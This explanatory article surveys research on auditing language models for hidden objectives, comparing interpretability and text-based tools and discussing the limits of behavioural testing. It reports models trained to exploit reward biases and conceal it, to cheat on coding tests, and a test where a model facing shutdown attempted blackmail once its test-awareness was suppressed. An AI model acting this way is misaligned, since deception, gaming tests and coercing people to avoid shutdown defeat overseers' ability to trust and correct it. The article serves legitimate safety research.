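Researchers use an *auditing game* to test whether a tool helps people find something they don't already know. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and auditors who don't know what the property is try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the systems that score its answers during training have biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model exploited these supposed biases and concealed that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered this hidden objective. The successful teams had both interpretability tools and access to the training data, while the fourth had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

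Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours that included a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

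The auditor could always chat with the model, and in each condition it also got one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a second language model judged any of them to be right. The table shows the overall results the paper gives for individual tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
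| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. Five others use the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

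Some internal tools helped in particular cases. The auditor found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with the best text tool.

A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time on these false leads.

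These success rates measure something like sensitivity. They give no false positive rate because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a harmless model, so a benchmark for detection would need to include harmless models.

The results may also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage in such games carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted clinical biases in models and gave an auditor internal tools, including the Jacobian lens, in addition to text. All three tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

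### The Jacobian lens in audits

The lens represents an activation as a list of words, which makes the lens easy to give to an auditor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several audits that used it.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. With no vectors deleted, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the team deleted the lens vectors for about thirty such words, the model identified the test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

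The deletion therefore exposed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed, but it doesn't show that the model lost a silent awareness of being tested. The deleted vectors are, by construction, the ones that make the model say these words, so its behaviour may have changed because its written reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The edited model was also compared with the unedited one, so some of the change may come from deleting vectors at all. Deleting equally prominent vectors for unrelated words would show how much.

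Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on two models trained to misbehave, one of them from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. At the start of that model's answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?", the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". These words never appeared in a version trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens didn't show them in either of the two cases where the team reports using it on the misbehaving model. An auditor who didn't know the objective would still have had to pick these two words out from others such as "chat" and "assistant".

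The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent in a clean version of the model. But these words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read. The experiment didn't test whether they indicate an intention to deceive.

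To measure evaluation awareness across many transcripts, the team built a score from the lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation", minus its average reading for 100 unrelated words. They compared the score with the flags from another tool, which describes activations in sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The probability that a flagged position scores higher than an unflagged one (the *AUC*) was 0.853, where 0.5 is chance.

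This shows that two tools tend to agree, though neither is known to be right. The AUC is also a poor guide to false alarms, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with 5% false positives would catch about 44% of the positions the other tool flags. At a base rate of 0.2%, only about 2% of the alarms would match the other tool.

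### Does the lens beat reading the text?

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, made a test in which each prompt has its own answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. When they told the model that it wasn't being evaluated, it used the sign in less than 1% of replies on every dataset they tested this way, which supports their interpretation of the sign as a marker of that belief.

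They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model started reasoning. They built each method on the original model, so it couldn't have learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC on four sets of prompts: real user conversations (WildChat), reasoning questions (BBH) and two collections about evaluation awareness.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
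|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, Anthropic's score | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Lens, best of 22 scores | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best activation-oracle score | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable on all four sets. The last three rows are probably too favourable, because the team picked the best version of each method using the same results. On BBH, all of the methods did worse than a much simpler one that used only the first word of the prompt. That word was either "Answer" or "Make", and it alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

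This is a somewhat unfair test of Anthropic's score. The trained model mostly reacts to exam-style questions, while the words "fictional" and "simulation" suit invented scenarios like the one about blackmail. The test also covers only one model, and training may have changed how that model represents evaluations. However, Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in other respects because the model relies on conspicuous cues.

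The automated audits in Anthropic's paper don't settle whether the lens helps an auditor either. An auditor read six transcripts and judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally, using the lens, a sparse autoencoder or the tool that writes sentences. The lens did slightly better than the autoencoder overall and about as well as the sentence tool in four of the six cases. But the correct answers came from research with the sentence tool, and every auditor had one of the three tools, so we can't tell how much any of them added to reading the transcript alone.

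The evidence so far supports using the lens to suggest what to investigate. It doesn't establish that an auditor with the lens finds more than an auditor who spends the same effort on the text.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

An auditor can follow up on a suspicious feature, but has nothing to follow up on if the search finds none. In the example about AI regulation, the auditor used the autoencoder's hint to ask about specific laws until the model's answers showed its bias. After that, the hint's reliability no longer mattered.

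Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* why this is especially serious for behavioural tests. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that has no such objective. If both are certain to pass, passing can't change the probability that the objective exists. They accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a model has a capability or to measure its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective.

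Their argument applies in full only to a model that hides perfectly. In AuditBench, chatting alone was enough to find a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so finding nothing would have been real evidence against that behaviour. The strength of such evidence depends on how often the test detects a property when it is present, which nobody knows for a kind of property they have never seen.

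A negative result from an internal detector has the same weakness. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden objective, and the detector has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 models, it misses 5 of the 100 with a hidden objective and correctly passes 9,405 others. A model that passes therefore has a 0.05% chance of having a hidden objective. But if the real objectives differ from those in the calibration set and the detector catches only 10% of them, it misses 90. The chance is then 0.95%, almost the same as the 1% before the test.

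Seth and Sankarapu think evidence from inside the model is necessary for such claims but not yet mature enough to be sufficient. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false positive rate, though if 1% of answers were deceptive, about half of the alarms would be false. Using such probes also requires access to the model's weights or activations, which outside inspectors rarely have.

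Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer backs a specific claim, for example that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an intervention on the activations, and a comparison from before and after safety training. An independent inspector would try to reproduce each one, judge it against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the results, including any failures. Agreement between the three would be more convincing than any one alone, but all three could still miss the same thing. If the pilot can't make such evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims.
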